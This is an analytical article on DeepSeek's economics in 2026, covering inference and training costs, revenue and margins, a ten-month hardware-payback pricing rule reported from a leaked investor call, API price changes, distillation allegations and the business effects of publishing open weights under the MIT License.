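Chips are the main cost of inference. In October, one Nvidia B300 cost about 2.4 million yuan in China, or roughly 475,000 yuan a year over five years. If the chip, its share of the server and the cooling draw 2 kilowatts, and electricity costs half a yuan per kilowatt-hour, a year's power costs less than 9,000 yuan. Power matters more for Huawei's chips, since several of them do the work of one B300. In the May 20 transcript, Liang says a company can write off Nvidia chips over five years but Huawei's over three at most, because after that Huawei's chips use too much electricity.

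A chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle. If DeepSeek buys enough chips for the busiest hour, some will sit idle at night, and using a chip only half the time doubles the hardware cost of each answer. DeepSeek can give spare chips to its researchers. According to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), it has also charged API customers half price outside peak hours since August, which gives them a reason to shift work to those hours.

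The model's design also affects the cost. V4.1-Flash has 763 billion weights but uses only 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. This design, called a "mixture of experts", divides the model into many parts and uses only a few of them to process each token, which saves a great deal of arithmetic. The chips still have to hold all 763 billion weights in memory, so the cost per answer is lowest when many people use the model at once.

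Free users add to these costs but bring in no revenue, because DeepSeek's chatbot has no advertisements and sells nothing inside the app. Liang told investors that these users were purely a cost for now, and that DeepSeek kept them because they might be useful later.

### Why agents use so many tokens

A chatbot reads a question and writes an answer, which may take a thousand tokens in all. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. To fix a program, for example, it might read a file, change a line, run a test, read the error message and try again.

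The model retains nothing between steps, so the agent's software has to send it the whole history each time. If a task starts with 50,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000, the model receives about 5 million tokens over 50 steps, or 5,000 times as many as in the short chat. The average request is 99,000 tokens long, close to the 98,000 in the performance figures DeepSeek published in December.

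The cost rises by less than 5,000-fold because most of those tokens are repeats. DeepSeek caches the results of earlier processing, so its chips process only what is new, and customers pay much less for the repeated part. Even so, agents need far more compute than chat. Sacra reports that DeepSeek's own agent application, Harness, had 1.54 million daily users on 4 November, up from about 271,000 at the end of September, and that DeepSeek put the application's daily use at about 92 trillion tokens. That is about 60 million tokens per user, and the daily total is nearly three times the amount of text DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro.

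### The accounts for January to July 2026

The best figures come from The Information's August article, *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. DeepSeek did not comment. The table also draws on 张's fuller summary, *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service.

| | Full year 2025 | January to July 2026 |
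|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 47 million yuan | 475 million yuan |
| Gross margin, whole company | unknown | 44.6% |
| Gross margin, API | unknown | 82.9% |
| Net loss | 935 million yuan | 715 million yuan |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion yuan | 11 billion yuan |

DeepSeek's losses grew from about 78 million yuan a month in 2025 to 102 million a month in 2026. 张 writes that the loss has narrowed, but is comparing seven months of 2026 with all of 2025.

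张 also finds that DeepSeek's API margin is far above the margins of its American competitors. The Standard's *DeepSeeks first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* reports that OpenAI had a gross margin of 39% in the first quarter and that Anthropic expects 63% for 2026, up from 40% in 2025. Those are company-wide margins, so the fair comparison is with DeepSeek's company-wide 44.6%, which is a little higher than OpenAI's and well below Anthropic's forecast.

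DeepSeek looks better than MiniMax, a Chinese competitor. TechNode reports that MiniMax made a gross profit of $20.8 million on revenue of about $117 million in the first half of 2026. If that profit covers the whole company, its gross margin was about 18%.

The gap between DeepSeek's two margins gives a rough idea of what free users cost. If nearly all the revenue came from the API, serving those customers cost about 81 million yuan. The company's direct costs were 263 million yuan, and the remaining 182 million probably went to the free chatbot. If so, free users cost more than twice as much in total to serve as paying ones. The estimate is uncertain because DeepSeek may count some of the cost of free users as marketing or research.

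After direct costs, DeepSeek had about 212 million yuan left. Since it lost 715 million, it must have had other net costs of about 927 million, probably mostly for research and salaries. Closing the free chatbot would have reduced the loss by only about a quarter.

### Why 11 billion yuan of spending produced a much smaller loss

DeepSeek spent about 23 times its revenue on infrastructure, yet its loss was only one and a half times its revenue. This is because a company pays for servers upfront, but its accounts spread the cost over the years it expects to use them.

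If DeepSeek had bought 11 billion yuan of equipment at an even pace from January to July, the average machine would have been in use for three and a half months. Depreciation for the period would be about 640 million yuan if the equipment were written off over five years, or about 1.07 billion yuan over three.

The actual charge was probably smaller, because much of the equipment was new or had not arrived. Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek had compute equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, that most of it had arrived in the previous month or two, and that many more machines were on the way. A company normally starts depreciating a machine only once it is ready for use, so a deposit on a server that arrives in September adds nothing to the loss in July.

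The 11 billion yuan also includes rented servers, whose cost counts in the months when DeepSeek uses them. The reports do not give the rented share, but revenue plus the loss comes to 1.19 billion yuan, which is roughly the total of all costs for the period. Unless DeepSeek had a lot of other income, such as interest or subsidies, most of the 11 billion must therefore have gone on purchases, deposits or rent for later months. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) rightly warns against calculating the loss by subtracting infrastructure spending from revenue.

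Later accounts will show more of this cost. If all 11 billion yuan went on equipment, spreading the cost over five years would add 2.2 billion yuan to annual expenses, or 3.7 billion over three. It is also unclear whether the reported loss includes the value of options granted to staff, which accounting rules treat as an expense. That value could be large at the company's new valuation.

### From 475 million yuan to $1 billion a year

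DeepSeek earned most of its January to July revenue late in that period. In July The Information put its annualized revenue at $400–500 million, or $33–42 million a month. Revenue for all seven months was $70.7 million, so July alone must have brought in about half of it. This is plausible because DeepSeek started the year low. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue was $12 million at the end of 2025.

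DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by September, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Its two sources credited a recent price rise and the models' continuing popularity. That is about 560 million yuan a month, more than DeepSeek earned in the first seven months of the year combined. DeepSeek would have to keep up that pace for a year to earn $1 billion.

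In May, Liang told investors that business customers might bring in several hundred million dollars in 2026. If revenue stays at September's level until December, the year's total will be about $445 million, so he was probably right.

Liang also said that revenue of $1 billion could make DeepSeek's cash flow positive and pay for research and everything else. At the API margin reported for the first seven months, $1 billion would leave about 5.6 billion yuan after direct costs. That may be enough for an accounting profit, but cash flow would still be negative if DeepSeek keeps buying chips at the planned rate of 20 billion yuan a year. Liang's claim therefore holds only if it excludes the expansion he was raising money for.

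### The ten-month rule

Liang told investors that DeepSeek sets its API prices to recover the market cost of a batch of equipment in ten months. He called the resulting profit reasonable, given the risk and the money DeepSeek had already invested.

The rule comes from the May 20 transcript. DeepSeek did not respond when the business newspaper Yicai asked about the document (刘, 2026, *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*), but an institution that invested in DeepSeek told another newspaper that the content was genuine (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). The document is therefore unlikely to be invented, though individual numbers may still be wrong.

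Suppose DeepSeek buys hardware for 100 million yuan. Under the rule, it has to bring in 10 million yuan a month, or 600 million over five years and 360 million over three. The five-year revenue is six times the hardware cost, though Liang called it "six times profit". After subtracting the hardware cost, the profit is five times that cost over five years and 2.6 times over three, before power, staff and other costs.

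The calculation assumes that customers keep the machines busy for years and that prices stay the same. If customers use only half the capacity, the ten months become twenty. The price of using a model also tends to fall as better models appear, so a server may earn much less in its fourth year than in its first.

Higher chip prices also lengthen the payback period. In April an eight-chip B300 server cost 7 million yuan in China, so by Liang's rule it had to earn 700,000 yuan a month. A server bought in October for 19 million yuan would do the same work, and at April's token prices would take 27 months to pay for itself. DeepSeek's price rise in August shortened that time, but the company will have to charge customers more to keep to the rule while chip prices climb.

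The technology blog kuber.studio compares the rule to the policy of Costco, an American retailer that limits its markups to about 14–15%. The comparison understates DeepSeek's markup, which is 500% on hardware over five years. Unlike a shop, DeepSeek has to pay for research out of that markup, but the rule is still very profitable. DeepSeek's low prices depend on needing little hardware for each answer. The blog argues more convincingly that renouncing profit is easier for a laboratory with a hedge fund behind it and too few chips to serve everyone.

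### The theoretical profit of 545%

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of inference with its V3 and R1 models. The figures were a theoretical revenue of $562,027 and a profit of 545% of cost, according to The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. That puts the cost at about $87,000 and the profit at 84.5% of revenue.

The $562,027 is what DeepSeek would have earned in a day if users had paid the full list price for all the traffic. Many used the free chatbot, and DeepSeek warned that its actual revenue was much lower. ChinaTalk mistakenly describes the figure as what R1's API earned on an average day.

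At that day's rate, DeepSeek would have earned about $205 million in a year, but Sacra estimates its actual 2025 revenue at about $7 million, or $19,000 a day. If traffic had stayed at that day's level, this revenue would have covered less than a quarter of the cost of inference. DeepSeek could therefore have had a wide margin on each paid request in 2025 and still lost money on inference overall.

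In *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, Beliūnas (2026) considers the strongest evidence that the transcript is accurate to be that the 545% figure matches the ten-month rule. The table adds the API margin from the 2026 accounts.

| | Revenue for each yuan of cost | Profit as a share of cost | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-month rule, five years | 6.0 yuan | 500% | 83.3% |
| Ten-month rule, three years | 3.6 yuan | 260% | 72.2% |
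| March 2025 disclosure | 6.45 yuan | 545% | 84.5% |
| API, January to July 2026 | 5.85 yuan | 485% | 82.9% |

The 2026 accounts are better evidence than the 2025 disclosure because they record what customers actually paid. They fit the rule closely if DeepSeek writes off its machines over five years. A prospectus would show how long DeepSeek expects them to last. The match is limited evidence for the rule because all these figures ultimately come from DeepSeek or people who have seen its finances, and the rule ignores power and staff. Part of the API margin may also come from older chips that DeepSeek bought for much less.

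### Data labeling

DeepSeek also needs people to label training data. They write example answers, correct mistakes or judge which of several answers is best, and developers use the results in post-training. Simple labeling is cheap, but a model meant to help lawyers or doctors needs examples from people who know law or medicine.

Liang told investors that DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality labeling as American laboratories. He said expert labeling cost as much in China as in the United States, whether DeepSeek outsourced it or did it in-house. So DeepSeek started with the cheaper data and used its own staff. Liang said "half of our core researchers" were labeling data, according to a translation by Momentum Works. This saves money on outside experts but takes time from some of the most sought-after researchers in China.

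Later in the meeting, an investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on post-training after the financing. Liang said it would, but that time was the bottleneck in labeling. Chinese laboratories had started only about half a year earlier, he said, and DeepSeek already had enough money to expand as fast as possible. He expected the laboratories to handle the problem fairly well within a year.

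These answers are hard to reconcile. Perhaps Liang meant that DeepSeek could not match total American spending, but that more money would not have helped it find and train experts any faster in the short run. If so, labeling was a weak reason to raise billions of yuan in June, though it may become a larger expense as the team grows. DeepSeek began recruiting specialists in medicine and law that month, which fits this reading.

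### Did inference costs force DeepSeek to raise money?

Paid inference cost DeepSeek at most about 81 million yuan in seven months and brought in several times as much. Free use cost an estimated 182 million yuan, equal to less than 2% of infrastructure spending. High-Flyer's fees in an ordinary year, about 5 billion yuan, would have covered that cost many times over.

A better argument that inference was a reason to raise outside money is that even a profitable service needs cash before it can grow. Under the ten-month rule, DeepSeek has to spend 1 billion yuan on hardware to earn another 100 million a month. If it put all its API revenue back into servers, its capacity would grow by about 10% a month, doubling in a little over seven months. Demand for agents can grow much faster than that, and outside money lets DeepSeek buy servers before customers have paid for them.

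Under the rule, July's revenue of roughly 220–280 million yuan would have required 2.2–2.8 billion yuan of hardware, about a quarter of what DeepSeek spent on infrastructure in seven months. High-Flyer could probably have paid for that too.

DeepSeek could also have raised its API prices, but no realistic price could have paid for its expansion in the first half of 2026. Liang told investors that doubling the price would hardly reduce use and would nearly double revenue. From January to July, that would have brought in less than 475 million yuan extra, about 4% of infrastructure spending.

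The cost of research explains the rest much better. According to 李 and 温, Liang said the largest American models used about 800 billion weights for each token, while Chinese models used tens of billions. He estimated that training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and said DeepSeek could not afford it even if it spent all 50 billion yuan from the first funding round.

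Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has the same problem. It had $142 million in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $317 million on research and development, according to Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge*. Its net loss was $308 million.

DeepSeek can use the same chips for research and for customers. Liang told investors he would rather hold chips than cash, because a bank paid about 2% interest while a chip earned back its price in ten months. However, he also said demand limited how much DeepSeek could earn from businesses. At the rate he described, 11 billion yuan of equipment would bring in 1.1 billion yuan a month if customers used all of it, about twice what DeepSeek was earning in September.

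## Low prices before and after the outside money

DeepSeek's reputation for low cost does not distinguish between three amounts: what it spends on training a model, what it spends on answering a request, and what it charges customers. These do not always change together. In August 2026, for example, DeepSeek sharply raised its API prices for models that were no larger than before.

### What V3 cost to train

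In December 2024, DeepSeek's technical report on V3 stated that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the work took about two months.

According to the report, the $5.6 million covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and data, and it counts the chips at an hourly rental rate rather than their purchase price. SemiAnalysis' estimate of $1.6 billion is for DeepSeek's whole fleet of servers, so the two numbers are compatible. After R1 came out, many people compared the $5.6 million with a rival's entire research budget, which is misleading.

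DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the size of the V4 models and the amount of training text, which is enough for a rough estimate of chip-hours. The arithmetic in a training run grows with the number of weights the model uses for each token multiplied by the number of tokens, so the table scales V3's chip-hours in proportion to that product. The figures for V4.1-Flash's size and training text come from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

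| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million (reported) | $5.6 million |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.1 million (estimate) | $4 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 8.2 million (estimate) | $16 million |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 3.7 million (estimate) | $7 million |

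The estimates are probably too low. They leave out the extra work of training on very long texts. They are also based on post-training making up as small a share of the total as it did for V3, but DeepSeek has since expanded post-training considerably.

Even so, $16 million is less than 1% of the $2.9 billion that DeepSeek hoped to spend on chips in 2026. The final training runs of its released models therefore cost too little to explain why it needed outside money. Better explanations are the many experiments before each run and the much larger models Liang wants to train.

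### The accusation of distillation

American officials have another explanation for cheap Chinese models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

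Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). DeepSeek had responded more narrowly in its September 2025 Nature article on R1, saying that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not collected them on purpose.

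The officials are right that distillation is standard. DeepSeek made V4 by training separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then distilling them into a single model. But those specialists were its own models, so this does not answer the charge that it copied competitors against their terms. DeepSeek's current filtering does not settle the matter either, because the V4.1-Flash report says the company excludes text from "less capable models", which would leave in text from stronger ones.

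If the accusation is true, distillation would have saved DeepSeek money mainly on data. Good answers from an American model can replace some of the expert labeling that Liang said DeepSeek could not afford. They would do much less to cut the chip-hours needed to train on trillions of tokens, so V3's $5.6 million training figure, which leaves out research and data, could be accurate even if DeepSeek had copied heavily.

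The size of that saving is unknown. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### Why V4.1-Flash is cheap to run

DeepSeek has published much better evidence about the cost of running its models, because anyone can inspect their design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks the parts, called experts, that process each token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) reports that V3's router picked 8 of 256 experts in each layer, so the model used 37 billion of its 671 billion weights, or about one eighteenth, for each token. V4.1-Flash uses six of 384 experts for each token in each of its 40 layers, plus one more that processes every token.

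V4.1-Flash also uses less computation per token to read a prompt than to write an answer. A model normally passes every prompt token through all its layers, and each layer stores a record that the model uses to write the answer. In V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 layers can take most of their records from the output of the lower 20, so most of the prompt has to pass through only the lower 20, which use 8 billion weights per token. Writing the answer takes all 40 layers and 16 billion weights per token. This suits agents, which read far more than they write.

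overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises R1 0528 prices, cuts V4.1 Flash prices* (2026) and Sacra put the model's total size at 763 billion weights, while DeepSeek (2026) gave 552 billion in its announcement of 10 September. According to the technical report, the main model has 552 billion weights, and a lookup table called Engram, which stores information about short sequences of tokens, has another 196 billion. The remaining 15 billion or so of the 763 billion probably belong to smaller parts, such as the one that processes images.

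The distinction affects the cost, because servers can keep the lookup table in ordinary memory and fetch entries as needed. The AI chips therefore have to hold only about 552 billion of the 763 billion weights.

DeepSeek has also shrunk the stored record of the text, which lets each chip serve more people at once. V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes of the chips' fast memory per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million-token prompt. V4-Flash needed about four times as much, and DeepSeek's first model would have needed 437 times as much.

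The cached records of repeated text, which DeepSeek keeps on disk for at least three days, now take up an eighth of the space they did before.

The savings are real, but DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

### API prices since 2024

DeepSeek charges separately for new input, output, and cached input, which is text its servers have recently processed. The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. Prices from August 2026 onwards are off-peak, and peak prices are double.

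| In force | Model | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2 | not offered | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| January 2025 | R1 | $0.14 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| 8 February 2025 | V3 | $0.07 | $0.27 | $1.10 |
| 5 September 2025 | V3.1 | $0.07 | $0.56 | $1.68 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | $0.028 | $0.28 | $0.42 |
| April 2026, launch | V4-Flash | $0.028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| April 2026, launch | V4-Pro | $0.145 | $1.74 | $3.48 |
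| May to mid-August 2026 | V4-Flash | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| May to mid-August 2026 | V4-Pro | $0.0036 | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| 16 August 2026 | V4-Flash | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 |
| 16 August 2026 | V4-Pro | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 |

The May prices come from DeepSeek's API page and the August prices from its *Models & Pricing* page. V4-Pro's original price comes from *LLM API 公開価格*, where the price tracker ai-price-two.vercel.app copied the official list on 7 May. The launch prices for cached input are inferred from *How DeepSeek V4 Price Cuts Rewrite the Cost Model for AI Agents* (2026), which reports that DeepSeek cut them to a tenth soon after the launch.

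V2's low price set off a price war in China. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba cut their prices, many of them selling at a loss, while DeepSeek made a small profit. In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said DeepSeek had not meant to start the war. He said it had added a modest margin to its costs and had not expected others to be so sensitive to price.

Prices have since risen as well as fallen. DeepSeek charged more for V3 than for V2, and more again for V3.1, while Liang and High-Flyer were still its only source of funding. Less than four weeks after V3.1's prices took effect, DeepSeek (2025) announced a cut of more than half with V3.2-Exp, which handles long texts more efficiently. The Decoder put the reduction at 50–75%. GuruFocus reported in *DeepSeek Unveils V3.2-Exp, Slashes API Costs Again* that the price of cached input fell from $0.07 to $0.028.

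### Did prices rise or fall in 2026?

DeepSeek's prices both rose and fell, which is why accounts of late summer 2026 seem to contradict each other. Reports that prices rose 2.3 to 4.5 times refer to August, when DeepSeek (2026) introduced separate peak and off-peak rates. That range matches V4-Pro's output price, which rose from $0.87 to $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak. Its price for cached input, which makes up most of what agents send, rose sixfold off-peak and twelvefold at peak.

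The lower prices for V4.1-Flash took effect on 10 September. They are 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for new input and 4 yuan for output off-peak, according to TechNode. In *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, Liu Xiaojie (2026) put the cut in the cached-input price at 60% and described the price war as continuing.

The September cut was large only compared with August prices. It brought off-peak input prices back to roughly V4-Flash's July level, but left off-peak output prices at about twice their July level. At peak times, input now costs about twice as much as in July and output about four times as much.

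DeepSeek also planned to switch V4-Pro customers to V4.1-Flash on 14 September and charge them the lower rates. It withdrew the plan before it took effect, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), so customers who stayed with V4-Pro did not automatically get the lower rates.

The peak rates apply from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, Monday to Friday. These 35 hours a week all fall outside normal American office hours, so Chinese businesses pay most of the peak charge. Zieminski (2026) explains in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* that earlier in the summer DeepSeek had planned to double its regular prices at peak times every day. The final version exempted weekends but also raised the off-peak rates.

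The September price cuts fit V4.1-Flash's design fairly well, which supports DeepSeek's statement that it was passing savings on to customers. The model uses 38% fewer weights than V4-Flash to read a token, and the price of new input fell by 32%. It uses 23% more weights to write a token, and the output price fell by only 9%. The biggest cut was for cached input, where DeepSeek had saved the most storage.

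### What rivals charge

Prices per token are hard to compare because the price of each kind of token varies by model and seller. The table therefore shows the price of one agent task, based on the 50-step example used earlier for inference costs. The agent sends about 4.8 million cached tokens and 150,000 new ones, and the model generates 50,000.

| Seller and model | Cost of the task |
|---|---|
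| DeepSeek, V4-Flash, July 2026 | 5 cents |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro, July 2026 | 13 cents |
| DeepSeek, V4-Flash, August 2026 | 10 cents off-peak, 20 at peak |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro, August 2026 | 30 cents off-peak, 61 at peak |
| DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 7 cents off-peak, 13 at peak |
| Morph, V4.1-Flash, October 2026 | 7 cents |
| InferenceNet, V4.1-Flash, October 2026 | 9 cents |
| Relace, V4.1-Flash, October 2026 | 10 cents |
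| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | $4.40 |

Whether DeepSeek became more expensive depends on which model a customer used before. A customer who switched to V4.1-Flash from V4-Flash pays about 40% more off-peak than in July, and almost three times as much at peak. One who switched from V4-Pro pays about half as much off-peak and roughly the same at peak, for a model that DeepSeek considers better. Both comparisons assume that the new model needs as many tokens as the old one.

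DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so other companies can sell the same models, and these companies are its closest competitors. In early October, ModelIndex's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 providers of V4.1-Flash. Morph, InferenceNet and Relace all charged less than a third of DeepSeek's off-peak price for new input, but three to five times as much for cached input. The example task therefore costs slightly more at Morph than at DeepSeek off-peak, but at peak times all three are cheaper than DeepSeek.

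Competition between these hosts can also make it look as if DeepSeek has changed its prices. In mid-November, the price of V4.1-Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell by 83%, and overfeed.news attributed this to DeepSeek. The old price, $0.30 for new input and $1.20 for output, was DeepSeek's peak rate. OpenRouter had probably started showing a cheaper host's price.

Other Chinese laboratories compete with DeepSeek on price as well as quality. On 31 July, the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the updated V4-Flash ahead of MiniMax's larger M3. He thought it might be the best value of any model for its ability. DeepSeek raised the price two weeks later. Beliūnas argues that Liang's ten-month rule also sets the terms of competition for other Chinese models with open weights, such as Kimi K3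 and GLM-5.2. This seems right as long as customers can easily leave a laboratory that charges much more for similar work.

The gap with American companies is much wider. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, V4-Pro outperformed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5. Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 at $5 per million tokens of new input and $25 per million tokens of output. The example task would have cost about four times as much with Opus 4.5 as with V4-Pro at its launch price, and about 35 times as much after DeepSeek's cuts.

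American companies have released stronger models since then. Liu Xiaojie reported that V4.1-Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in several of DeepSeek's published tests of programming and office automation, but trailed both on graduate-level science. Franzen (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside tests suggested that the model offered better value for money but no clear lead in intelligence. DeepSeek's lower price does not help customers whose tasks only the best models can complete.

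### Will outside money end the low prices?

One view is that DeepSeek kept its prices low because a shortage of chips forced it to use them efficiently, and a rich owner let it pass most of the savings on to customers. Outside investors will want a return, and a company preparing to list has good reason to show fast-growing revenue. On this view, the August price rise, two months after the first funding round closed, was the start of a move away from low prices.

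The revenue figures partly support this. DeepSeek roughly doubled its off-peak prices in August, and its annualized revenue at least doubled between July and September, much as Liang had predicted in May. New customers must account for some of that increase, but investors will have seen how much the company can earn by charging more.

The other view is that Liang chose low prices as a policy and the new money makes the policy easier to keep. DeepSeek's API margin was about 83% before the August rise, so it did not need investors to subsidize each request. It also made its biggest price cut of the year while it was seeking their money. The 75% discount on V4-Pro was due to expire at the end of May, but Zieminski says DeepSeek decided to make it permanent on 22 May, two days after Liang met with investors.

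The record since June fits the second view better, though not perfectly. If investors had pushed DeepSeek to earn more, it would have had little reason to cut prices again on 10 September, when it was negotiating a second round and preparing to go public. On 17 October it released an improved version of V4.1-Flash at the same price, according to Yotta Labs, although the price of Nvidia servers in China had more than doubled since June. OpenRouter's listing suggests the price had still not changed by mid-November, after the second round.

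A shortage of chips explains the August price rise at least as well as pressure from investors does. Peak pricing is most useful to a company that cannot serve everyone at once, and DeepSeek said it wanted to balance demand. If so, the shortage was pushing prices up, and outside money should help bring them down, as long as DeepSeek can find more chips to buy.

Scarcity could still have kept prices low in the long run by forcing DeepSeek to become efficient. According to The Low Down's translation of the May 20 transcript, Liang told investors that American laboratories take cost less seriously because they do not have to. By the same logic, a richer DeepSeek might become less careful about costs. There is no sign of that yet. V4.1-Flash, which came out three months after the first round closed, was mainly meant to reduce the cost of long tasks, though most of the work on it probably began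 before the money arrived.

Liang's reasons for keeping prices low were partly moral. He told investors that the founders had not set out to get rich. But most of what he said about prices was a forecast about the market. He said "a very high profit margin would be abnormal" because too many companies can build good models, differing only in how soon and at what cost. He expected three or four serious competitors to remain in China, with prices already low enough for a price war.

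A forecast like this protects customers less than a promise would. Liang's argument for a modest profit would weaken if DeepSeek developed a model that nobody else could match, or if most of its Chinese rivals gave up. He also told investors that DeepSeek, unlike the research laboratory Bell Labs, has to make money. He said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would put everything into selling API access, which he thought could support a listed company in the worst case.

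Not all of the investors want higher prices. Tencent, for example, offered V4.1-Flash in its programming tools WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy on the day it was released. Higher token prices would help Tencent as a shareholder but could hurt it as a customer, unless it ran the model on its own servers.

For now, competition from other hosts limits DeepSeek's prices more than Liang's intentions do. At September's pace, a 10% price rise would bring in about $100 million more a year, almost all of it profit, if every customer stayed. But other hosts already charge less for V4.1-Flash at peak times, and a further rise would make them cheaper at other hours too, giving customers more reason to leave.

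## Open weights: why DeepSeek publishes its models and whether it will go on

In March 2025 Liang was reluctant to take outside money because it might change DeepSeek's free, open models, according to GZERO Media. He took it fifteen months later, on terms that gave investors almost no say. DeepSeek has kept publishing its models since then, but in December it set safety conditions for releasing the most capable ones.

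### What the MIT License permits

People who use DeepSeek's free chatbot depend on its servers, so DeepSeek or a government can cut them off. Italy and South Korea have moved to block or pause the app, according to Sacra. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model on their own machines, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch because DeepSeek does not publish the training data or code.

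ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 under the MIT License, a text of fewer than 200 words. Users get no warranty, but they may run, change and sell the model as long as they include the copyright notice and license text with any copies. Latent's *DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash* (2026) contrasts this with the license for Meta's Llama models, under which companies with more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out had to ask Meta's permission to use it. Tencent, whose WeChat app has over a billion users, can use DeepSeek's models without asking permission.

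DeepSeek could release its next model on stricter terms or not at all, but it cannot recall copies that people already have. *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Doets, 2026) reports that DeepSeek retired older Flash versions from its API when the new model came out in September. Doubleword, an outside host, kept serving the April version until 30 October, according to its *DeepSeek V4-Flash*. Customers whose software used the old model therefore had several more weeks to switch, and could have kept running it indefinitely on their own servers.

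### How DeepSeek earns money from models anyone can copy

Liang told investors that business customers were DeepSeek's largest source of revenue. Those customers could have gotten the weights for free, so ChinaTalk concludes that they must be paying for the API.

Running a large model privately makes sense only for customers with a lot of steady work. An eight-chip B300 server cost about $550,000 in the United States in April. DeepSeek charges about 7 cents off-peak for the 50-step agent task used earlier to compare prices. A customer could buy about 8 million such tasks for the price of the server, or 4,500 a day for five years. At October's server price in China, the figure is about 23,000 a day. Peak prices would halve both daily figures, but a customer with its own server also has to pay for power, space and engineers.

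DeepSeek's (2026) documentation for its July model, V4-Flash-0731, gives an example setup that uses only four chips, but serving many people cheaply takes far more hardware. When it announced V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) invited anyone planning a deployment with 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch. If those GPUs were B300s, they would cost about $140 million at April's American price, or 4.75 billion yuan at October's Chinese price.

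Liang went further and claimed that outside hosts could not make a profit at DeepSeek's prices. He told investors that competitors such as Alibaba or Tencent probably had costs several times as high, because they had not done the same work to make their systems efficient. He said that knowing DeepSeek's methods is not enough, because small companies lack the people to copy them and large ones have trouble organizing their people.

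DeepSeek's own accounts make this doubtful. From January to July, its API brought in 5.85 yuan for each yuan of direct cost. A host charging the same prices with four times the direct costs would still have a gross margin of 32%, and it would lose money only if its costs were almost six times DeepSeek's. Foreign hosts also pay far less for chips. The 31 companies that offered V4.1-Flash that month cannot all have expected to lose money on it.

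Liang's argument about much higher prices was more convincing. If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit, he said, a host with twenty times its costs could still undercut it. Publishing the weights therefore limits DeepSeek's price to roughly what the next most efficient host would need to charge. He thought DeepSeek's current profit was low enough to be safe, and that the ratio of about six might eventually fall to three or four.

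### Where the money goes instead

Hosts such as Fireworks AI and Together AI sell access to DeepSeek's models and keep the revenue. ByteDance includes DeepSeek-V4 in a coding subscription alongside its own model and several others. Sacra sees this as an attempt to make the models interchangeable, so that developers become ByteDance's customers rather than DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek also earns nothing when organizations install its models themselves. After R1 came out, many Chinese companies and government bodies connected it to their internal systems, though ChinaTalk thinks much of this was a fad. DeepSeek even lets API customers use its models' answers to train their own models.

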